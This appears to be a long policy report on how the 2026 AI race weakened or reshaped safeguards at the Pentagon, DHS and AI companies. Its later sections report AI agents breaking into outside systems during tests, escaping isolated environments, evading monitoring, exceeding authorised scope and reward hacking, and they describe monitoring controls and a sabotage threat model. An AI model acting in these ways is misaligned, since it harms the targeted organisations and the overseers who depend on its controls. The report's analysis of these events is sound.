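Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, argues openly for accepting more risk. Under the heading "Speed Wins", it calls military AI a race and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it.)

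Hegseth told the CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". The Pentagon had taken 18 months to vet Anthropic, but that covered a new supplier as well as its model, so a new version from an approved company should take less time. A month is enough to run standard tests, and outside researchers will have found some of the model's faults by then, but it leaves very little time to look for a backdoor or learn which tasks staff can trust the model with.

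The strategy also requires officials to eliminate "blockers" where these hold up experiments and fielding. The listed blockers include "test and evaluation and certification", along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law, which includes most of the Pentagon's own rules on AI. It is not publicly known which of these rules the board has waived.

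Managers of the strategy's seven main projects report every month on how fast they deploy AI, and the CDAO ranks a longer list of projects by speed and impact. Hegseth did not ask for a matching measure of errors, although "impact" might include some of them. A manager who spends three extra weeks on testing will therefore look slower in the next report, while the faults those tests catch may not appear there.

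The strategy did not repeal any particular test, but it gave officials the power to skip tests and a reason to do so. The stated reason is competition, since the text refers to a race or an arms race five times. But the unclassified part does not name a rival country or describe anything a rival has done. The passage on "responsible AI" has little to do with rivals either. It rejects diversity programmes and "ideological 'tuning'" of models, and orders the "any lawful use" clause that led to the break with Anthropic.

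### NSPM-11 and the rules it replaced

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, went further by rescinding National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) "and associated guidance". President Biden had signed NSM-25 in October 2024. The guidance issued with it banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it, though their chief AI officers could waive some of these duties.

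The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

NSPM-11 does contain safeguards of its own. The White House requires "rigorous" testing of AI systems across the national security agencies, and it defines the qualities they should have. One is robustness, the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including some the system was not designed for. Officials also had to produce:

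- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies (within 90 days)
- a plan for more computing power, including a range for testing AI if Congress pays for it (within 90 days)
- standard methods for testing AI and checking that it keeps working (within 120 days)
- a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices for every agency (within 120 days).

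Standard test methods could improve on the old arrangement if they let one agency rely on another's results. However, the old rules ended the day Trump signed the memorandum, and the replacement policy was not due for three months. In the meantime, agencies had only their own internal policies and whatever the law required.

The 90-day deadlines fell on 3 September and the 120-day deadlines on 3 October. By early December there was no public sign that agencies had met any of them, but they could have done so without the public knowing. White House officials review the test methods and the risk strategy before publication, and an annex to the memorandum, also due in September, is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether agencies are carrying out the new testing duties.

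The memorandum gives mixed reasons for its policy. It accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" and of making the military dependent on single suppliers, and accuses competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), also says that NSM-25 burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". Breaking Defense interpreted the memorandum as an invitation to every American AI company except Anthropic, with a waiver that let the National Security Agency keep using Anthropic's Mythos model.

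### The Homeland Security waiver

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control and immigration enforcement, has also made its AI rules easier to set aside. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including bans on certain uses of AI. The officer must consult other officials and record the reasons, and cannot waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy.

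The department kept its ban on relying solely on AI for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or refusals of government benefits. But the revision lets the chief AI officer waive the directive's requirements, including this ban, where no other law or policy imposes them. Previously, an official who wanted an exception would have had to get the directive changed.

The revision also changed when a person must oversee an AI system. The previous version, from January 2025, required oversight of AI that affected people's safety or rights, and of AI used for significant or final decisions. The new version requires it for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. An agency could avoid the requirement by arguing that a risk score is only one of several things its officers consider, which would leave out some of the cases where automation bias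 matters most.

### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so the Pentagon official who told Bloomberg in June that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" was promising more than it requires.

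NSPM-11 ordered an updated directive by 3 September. By early December, the Pentagon had not announced one and there were no press reports of one. Congress may know more, because the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify it within 30 days of changing the directive. The latest public version is from 2023.

The update could make the rule stricter, looser or just clearer. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for adjusting the existing definitions to address disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Even a small change of wording could have a large effect. If a weapon does not count as autonomous when an AI agent picks the target and an officer clicks "approve", it may avoid senior review even though the review requirement remains in place.

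Military doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should operate, has already changed. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without telling the public. According to NDTV, which carried Bloomberg's account, a chapter on the future suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". This forecast does not exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09, but planners and weapons buyers will read it as a sign of what to plan for and buy next.

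The same doctrine has new guidance on reducing harm to civilians, and tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. Hegseth had already cut most of the staff who specialised in preventing harm to civilians, which left fewer people to apply the new guidance.

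Competition is one of the doctrine's stated reasons, but work on the revision may have begun before the current administration. The Joint Staff called the revision the result of a "multi-year process", and the previous version dated from September 2024. Officers who expect faster wars might have written much the same chapter under another president.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new command, under a four-star officer, to supply drones and other autonomous systems to all the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He based his argument on the spread of cheap, precise weapons. The war in Ukraine gives it some support, since drones have caused about 70 per cent of Russian casualties there, by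 one estimate.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 for the start of limited operations, and writes that Congress must authorize the command's creation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says instead that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may well not act.

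These plans repeal no safeguard, but a Senate bill for a similar command would give that command authority over operational testing, meaning trials under realistic conditions with ordinary troops. The organisation responsible for getting drones into service quickly would then also judge whether they were ready. Troops who have to take a drone into battle do have a strong interest in finding out whether it works, but they have less reason to look for faults that would mainly harm civilians or appear only after months of use.

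### Rules kept with fewer people

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it worked. The office approves test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. CNN later reported that the cut followed concern among officials about the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome, the administration's missile-defence programme.

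The law still requires the office to do its job, but the office now has half as many staff. The effect on AI is hard to measure because the cut applied to the testing of every kind of weapon, and the armed services carry out most of the trials themselves. The main loss is the Pentagon's capacity to check the services' work independently.

Officials can want faster procurement without wanting less testing. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies, partly to get new weapons to troops sooner.

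In October 2026 the GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division had three of its ten authorised posts filled in February. Officials did not expect to fill the rest while the division's parent office, the CDAO, was being restructured. The division leads the Pentagon's red-teaming of frontier models, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's profile of its chief, *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*. This work increases as the Pentagon installs new models more often.

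The GAO also asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, reports the ten officials' answers. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six general principles in a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field.

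The last figure is partly good news, because a team that has found risks has at least looked for them. Some projects were also at an early stage, so their monitoring plans might reasonably be unfinished. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that a majority reported taking at least first steps towards applying the tenets. Ten answers from people describing their own work cannot show how common the problems are across 300 projects. But it is a weakness that an official in charge of a military AI project does not know whether anyone will monitor its performance.

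Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, so the four projects broke no rule. The Pentagon also doesn't know how well the tenets work. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the CDAO counted the completed tasks in its responsible-AI plan but had no measure of whether those tasks made AI systems more trustworthy.

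Many of these problems are older than the January 2026 strategy. The responsible-AI plan dates from 2022, and 29 of its 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026. The Pentagon had aimed to complete 56 per cent of the tasks by the end of the 2024 financial year, but a year and a half later it had completed 55 per cent. The council that coordinates the work stopped meeting in late 2024, before Trump took office, and started again in August 2025. Under the 2022 plan, the council was supposed to have a charter, but the GAO found four years later that it still had none.

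Officials told the GAO that the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI and government-wide material on AI risks. They did not blame the lapse on a decision to move faster. Competition may have contributed indirectly, if the rush to adopt generative AI created that work, but the office's small size and heavy workload are enough to explain the lapse. It is also unclear how many of the ten posts had ever been filled, so the shortage may predate the current administration.

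The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, eight days after the report came out.

### Rules added

The Pentagon has also introduced safeguards. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Developers must treat code written by AI as unverified and give it the same or similar review and security testing as code written by people. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models they used, so that the Pentagon can find software written with a model that turns out to be faulty.

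The Pentagon instruction "Accelerated Mission Software" promotes AI as a way to deliver software faster, but it also adds a human check at the point where an error could do the most damage. This is evidence that competition does not always remove safeguards. Like most Pentagon rules, however, the instruction is not a law passed by Congress, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive it. Human review could also become a formality if AI produces code much faster than reviewers can read it.

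Laws are harder to set aside. The board cannot waive a statute, and Congress has put several limits and duties into law:

- **Testing.** Major weapons programmes must complete operational tests before they go into full production.
- **Autonomous weapons.** The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- **Nuclear weapons.** The same act makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.
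- **Assessing models.** The act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models.

These provisions bind any administration until Congress changes them, but they leave large gaps. The testing law covers major programmes, and a language model bought through a software contract may never count as one. Congress can learn about problems from reports, but it then has to act on them. The GAO asked lawmakers to order the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations that the Pentagon had left open, on defining responsibilities for AI and identifying its AI workforce. In September three Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon that its adoption of AI seemed to be outpacing its governance, but they are in the minority and their letter is not binding.

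### Whether competition explains the changes

Officials gave competition as a reason for the January strategy, NSPM-11 and the targeting doctrine. They may have believed it, or they may have used it to justify changes they wanted anyway. Comparing cases is more informative than reading their explanations.

Biden's NSM-25 also warned that the United States could lose ground to its rivals and called for faster adoption of AI, but it included bans and compulsory tests. Trump rescinded it less than two years later. If rivalry alone determined the rules, the two presidents should have chosen more similar ones. The race may have become closer after Biden issued the memorandum, most visibly in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came near the best American ones of the time. But the change of party is at least as good an explanation, especially for the attacks on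 "ideological" rules.

The Department of Homeland Security also loosened its rules on AI, even though it does not face a foreign military that might field a better system first. It dropped language about equity and inclusivity at the same time, and its new standard for human oversight follows a government-wide policy on AI. A general wish to reduce regulation explains these changes better than competition with other countries does.

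Frustration with procurement could explain the cut to the testing office, which affected ships and aircraft as much as AI. It could also explain Hegseth's complaint in a January speech about committees that take months or years to decide anything. Many people who see no AI race share that complaint.

There is less evidence that AI companies lobbied for weaker safeguards. They benefit when the Pentagon buys new models quickly and tests them briefly, and NSPM-11 promises them "deep, proactive partnerships". This gives them a motive, but it doesn't show that they asked for weaker testing. The administration also imposed the "any lawful use" clause, which at least one major supplier fought in court rather than accept.

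These explanations can all be partly true. An official who already dislikes a review can abolish it more easily if colleagues believe that China is catching up. Competition then weakens the safeguard even though it was not the original motive. Competition probably had the most influence on the 30-day rule and the treatment of testing as a "blocker", because the only complaint in both cases was delay. It had the least to do with the responsible-AI council, which stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth declared that speed wins.

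The January strategy also fits the race models less well than its wording suggests. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone knows where the teams stand, a team with a large lead can be careful and still win. The strategy claims that the United States is already ahead, yet it treats caution as the greater risk. Officials may privately think the lead is small or expect it to disappear quickly. But the strategy has no provision for slowing down if the lead grew, or for restoring a test if the Pentagon learned that a rival had kept its own tests.

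The best evidence would be the Barrier Removal Board's records, which should show which requirements it waived, for which systems, and whether applicants cited a rival or only a deadline.

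## Safeguards at the companies that supply the AI

If the Pentagon deploys a new model within 30 days of its release, as Hegseth ordered, it has to rely largely on tests the developer has already run. It also inherits any faults that arose in training. For example, a model may learn to get high scores in training without doing the intended task, which developers call reward hacking. It may then take similar shortcuts on a government network.

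A ministry can test a finished model, but it usually can't inspect how the developer trained it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with sensitive details such as its training methods removed. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June order asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Early access gives officials more time to test models but doesn't reveal what went into training them.

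One of the dangers Anthropic plans for is sabotage, meaning harm done by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. It expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successor, and perhaps later in governments. If a model did interfere in this way, a government that bought the successor would be buying a sabotaged system.

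### Promises the companies changed

In 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, Google promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that promise on 4 February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In Google's *Responsible AI*, executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead. They did not mention the promise or explain why competition required Google to drop it. Ten months later, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil.

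The promise had limited what Google would sell, not how carefully it tested its models. In the same post, Google announced new recommendations for preventing model theft and a procedure for limiting the misuse of models. So the change suggests that Google had become more willing to do defence work, but it is poor evidence that its models became less safe.

OpenAI's change affects testing and protection more directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level makes existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI promises safeguards during its development as well. But in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that "we may adjust our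 requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

To use this provision, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce its own change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI therefore could not use the provision to weaken its safeguards first, but it could lower them nearly to the level of a careless rival's.

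The reasoning behind OpenAI's provision is that protecting one model does little good if a criminal can use another company's unprotected model instead. This makes sense for misuse by the public, but OpenAI did not limit the provision to misuse. The reasoning does not apply to a ministry's worry that its own AI agent will take unauthorised actions, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's model any safer to run.

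Anthropic was the most explicit in citing competition as its reason for changing its safety commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and more careful companies could no longer study how to make AI safe. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

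Anthropic now makes its promises depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a significant lead | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Delay as needed to match or exceed them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
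| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not list the last situation, but it follows from the other three. Judging by race models, it also seems the most dangerous, and it may well be the most likely.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because it expected others to be careless, and it would restore much of the promise if it had strong evidence that they were not. This is the clearest documented case of race-to-the-bottom reasoning at an AI company, although Anthropic weakened a promise rather than skipping a test. The new policy also added risk reports, outside reviews of them, and public safety goals that Anthropic says are not firm commitments. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks than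 before, but have less assurance that Anthropic would stop because of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work later that year. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

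OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The company also isolated its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and extended its monitoring. If the monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. It wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

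OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level in hacking. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a slowdown rather than a halt. By 18 August, some work on Astra was continuing under OpenAI's strictest controls, while much of the rest remained paused. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether it had specified those controls before the work continued.

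OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run, which it had held back longer than the rest. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company released the model two days later but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

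By then OpenAI had built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed both the test and Astra's training, so an outside test would be more convincing. Given Sol's result, a ministry that wants a version with fewer restrictions would need to know which safeguards prevent this behaviour before asking the company to remove any.

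Despite the August repairs, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses the agents found, and it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

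Outsiders have not fully confirmed OpenAI's repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed further weaknesses on 22 October that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

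Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

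### Agents and government systems

The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites during the summer. Probing can mean only looking for weaknesses, so the report is not evidence that the agents got in. OpenAI disclosed the incidents publicly in late September, shortly before it announced the pause, though the agencies may have heard about them earlier.

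By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, a figure that does not separate governments from companies. The fixes it has described are tighter network restrictions, wider monitoring, and better ways to shut an agent down. These are changes to OpenAI's own systems and apply to all of these cases.

Unlike the supplier problems described earlier, these incidents can affect a government that buys nothing from the company. The government also depends on the company for a warning. OpenAI could not have warned anyone about the Hugging Face break-in during the week before it found out. It told the White House when it decided to delay Astra, but a White House official told Axios that this notification was voluntary.

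### Why the companies slowed down

Incidents best explain when the companies acted, since OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's all followed a break-in or an escape. OpenAI said its August measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and Astra's abilities did give the company a separate reason to act. But it also tightened controls on work it had left unmonitored until July.

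Liability and reputation may have mattered too. A company whose agents break into other firms' systems risks lawsuits, and a bank or ministry may hesitate to buy from a developer that can't contain its own models. OpenAI gave neither reason in its August and September posts, so how much either mattered is guesswork.

OpenAI paused despite competition and without waiting for its rivals to pause first, which counts against the view that a company can't sensibly act alone. But its training pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, so they probably did little to weaken its position, whereas Anthropic was worried about a pause that might last until a missing safeguard was built. OpenAI's shelving of a nearly finished model is stronger evidence that safety can outweigh competition, because the company gave up sales as well as time.

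All of these decisions also followed failures that the companies could see. Hidden faults, such as backdoors, might never prompt a pause.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both men supported a slower pace, but neither promised to slow down alone. They had a commercial interest in the proposal, since a coordinated slowdown could help the leading companies keep their lead.

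### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) In this one-page document, each company agrees to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems
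2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive reports on them.

These duties address real failures, such as the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face incident, which an internal team or outside auditor might have found. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and the signatories said only that it might make sense to turn its measures into law later. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although Microsoft is one of the Pentagon's eight AI suppliers and Palantir makes Maven.

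Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still comply. The four duties also do not require a company to tell a government about an incident or to stop training when a control fails. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts this light approach with the June order, under which the government would examine models before their release. That scheme is voluntary too.

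CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance.

The accord could still ease competition because it applies to six companies, five of which compete directly to build the best models. Anthropic has said it will match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a good case for safety, and outside audits could provide some of that evidence. But the accord requires only that auditors report to each company's own board, so the companies would have to choose to share the findings with one another or the public.

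## The case for speed and what is known about rivals' safeguards

Officials who favour rapid adoption accept that AI can fail, but they argue that waiting for better safeguards also leaves a state vulnerable and is usually the greater danger. Their argument depends partly on whether rivals are moving faster with weaker safeguards. Officials often assume this without documenting it.

### Why delay may be the greater danger

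Speed can decide a fight by itself. Suppose an enemy moves its missile launchers every 12 hours. A staff that takes a day to find and strike a launcher will miss it, however careful the analysis, but one that takes six hours has a chance. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief in 2026 that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster, has better data from operations and connects them to command systems. Having the best models would then help little, because public estimates put the leading open Chinese models only three to seven months behind the best American ones, and armed forces take years to absorb new technology.

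Waiting also means keeping old systems, which have their own faults. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays *New York Times* reporting from August 2026, reports that officials at the US National Security Agency defended their use of Anthropic's Mythos model by arguing that finding and fixing flaws in military systems would be much harder without it. A recently departed senior official compared giving it up entirely to "unilateral disarmament". That comparison is partly about offensive use, since the agency was also using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

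Armed forces also learn by using a system. In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for putting AI in operators' hands, gathering feedback "within days not years" and updating software faster than an enemy can adapt. A test range cannot reproduce tricks the enemy has not invented yet. An army that starts late therefore lacks data and practice, and it may not learn which safeguards it needs until a war has begun.

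The claim that slow review causes deaths has a well-known precedent outside AI. In February 2005 US Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested about 1,200 vehicles built to survive mines and roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles its top priority until May 2007, and Franz Gayl, a science adviser to the Marine Corps, later argued that the delay had led to hundreds of deaths. But the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan found that the vehicles saved few more lives than cheaper armoured ones. The delay also had more to do with budgets and doubts about the request than with safety tests.

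These reasons support early use more clearly than they support skipping tests. An army can learn a great deal by giving a system to a few units, without relying on it everywhere. Estes himself said that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was the gap between a prototype and "trusted operational use", and that closing it required, among other things, clean data, clear authority, human accountability and the ability to audit a system. On that view, getting AI into use requires some safeguards.

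### Comparing the expected losses

The strategy's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" compares two expected losses. Let d be the amount by which delay raises the chance of a major loss, such as a defeat, and D the size of that loss. Let f be the chance of a shared failure that testing would have prevented, and F its size. Speed is the better choice if

dD > fF

Suppose that delay adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a loss of 100, which adds 2 to the expected loss. If hasty fielding brings a 3 per cent chance of a shared failure with a loss of 50, it adds only 1.5, so speed is the better choice. If the chance of failure is 6 per cent, haste adds 3 and delay is better. The two choices are equal at 4 per cent.

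Nobody could reliably tell a 3 per cent failure rate from a 6 per cent one with the evidence available. Even if a state had fielded 100 comparable systems this way, it would expect about three failures at the lower rate and six at the higher, and chance variation would often hide the difference.

The comparison also treats the failure and the war as separate events. If an enemy found the fault and waited for a war to exploit it, the loss might be 100 instead of 50. The expected loss from the 3 per cent chance of failure would then be 3, and speed would be the worse choice.

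Nor does a state have to choose between no testing and a full review. Suppose that the 2 points come from a 12-month review and build up evenly, so that two months of delay cost a sixth as much. Suppose too that the first two months of testing prevent half of the failures:

| Choice | Cost of delay | Cost of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field at once | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Test for 2 months | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
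| Test for 12 months | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The short review is the best of the three options, followed by fielding at once and then the full review. The state gains more from the short review than it loses by waiting only if the review prevents more than about 22 per cent of the failures.

All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for any state. To measure d, researchers would need to know how crises and wars turn out with and without a particular system. Officials instead publish the number of users and the hours saved. Security agencies have no long record of AI failures from which to estimate f, like the one nuclear engineers use. D and F depend on how people value lives, territory and money. The share of serious faults that each month of testing catches is the easiest to measure, because developers could count the faults, but the Pentagon has not published that either.

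In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, recall earlier exaggerated promises about military technology. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Congress's auditors found that US-led forces had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed. If officials overestimate AI in the same way, they also overestimate d.

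The balance between the risks of delay and of faults differs from one system to another, so one sentence in a strategy cannot settle it for all of them. Delaying software that drafts personnel forms hardly affects the chance of losing a war, and a fault in it may also do little harm. For missile defence, either a delay or a fault could do enormous harm.

### China's official rules

The size of d depends heavily on what rivals do, and American officials who argue for speed usually have China in mind. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) called for human control of AI weapons and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. It also called on states to regulate military AI in tiers and avoid the "premature use" of technologies that might have serious consequences.

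Taken literally, this is more cautious than the Pentagon's current approach. But the diplomats were addressing all countries, and they named no tests and no office to enforce the principles on China's own forces. In a paper for UN talks the following year, China (2022) said states should balance humanitarian concerns with "legitimate defense development", which could allow most weapons a state might want.

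The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has binding rules on testing. Grevatt reports in *China introduces equipment testing guidelines* that President Xi Jinping signed regulations on testing and appraising military equipment. Chan writes in *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules* that the regulations give the armed forces a direct say in how manufacturers design and test weapons. The regulations cover equipment in general, so they are evidence that China's leaders want weapons that work, but not of how the PLA tests AI.

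### What the PLA is buying

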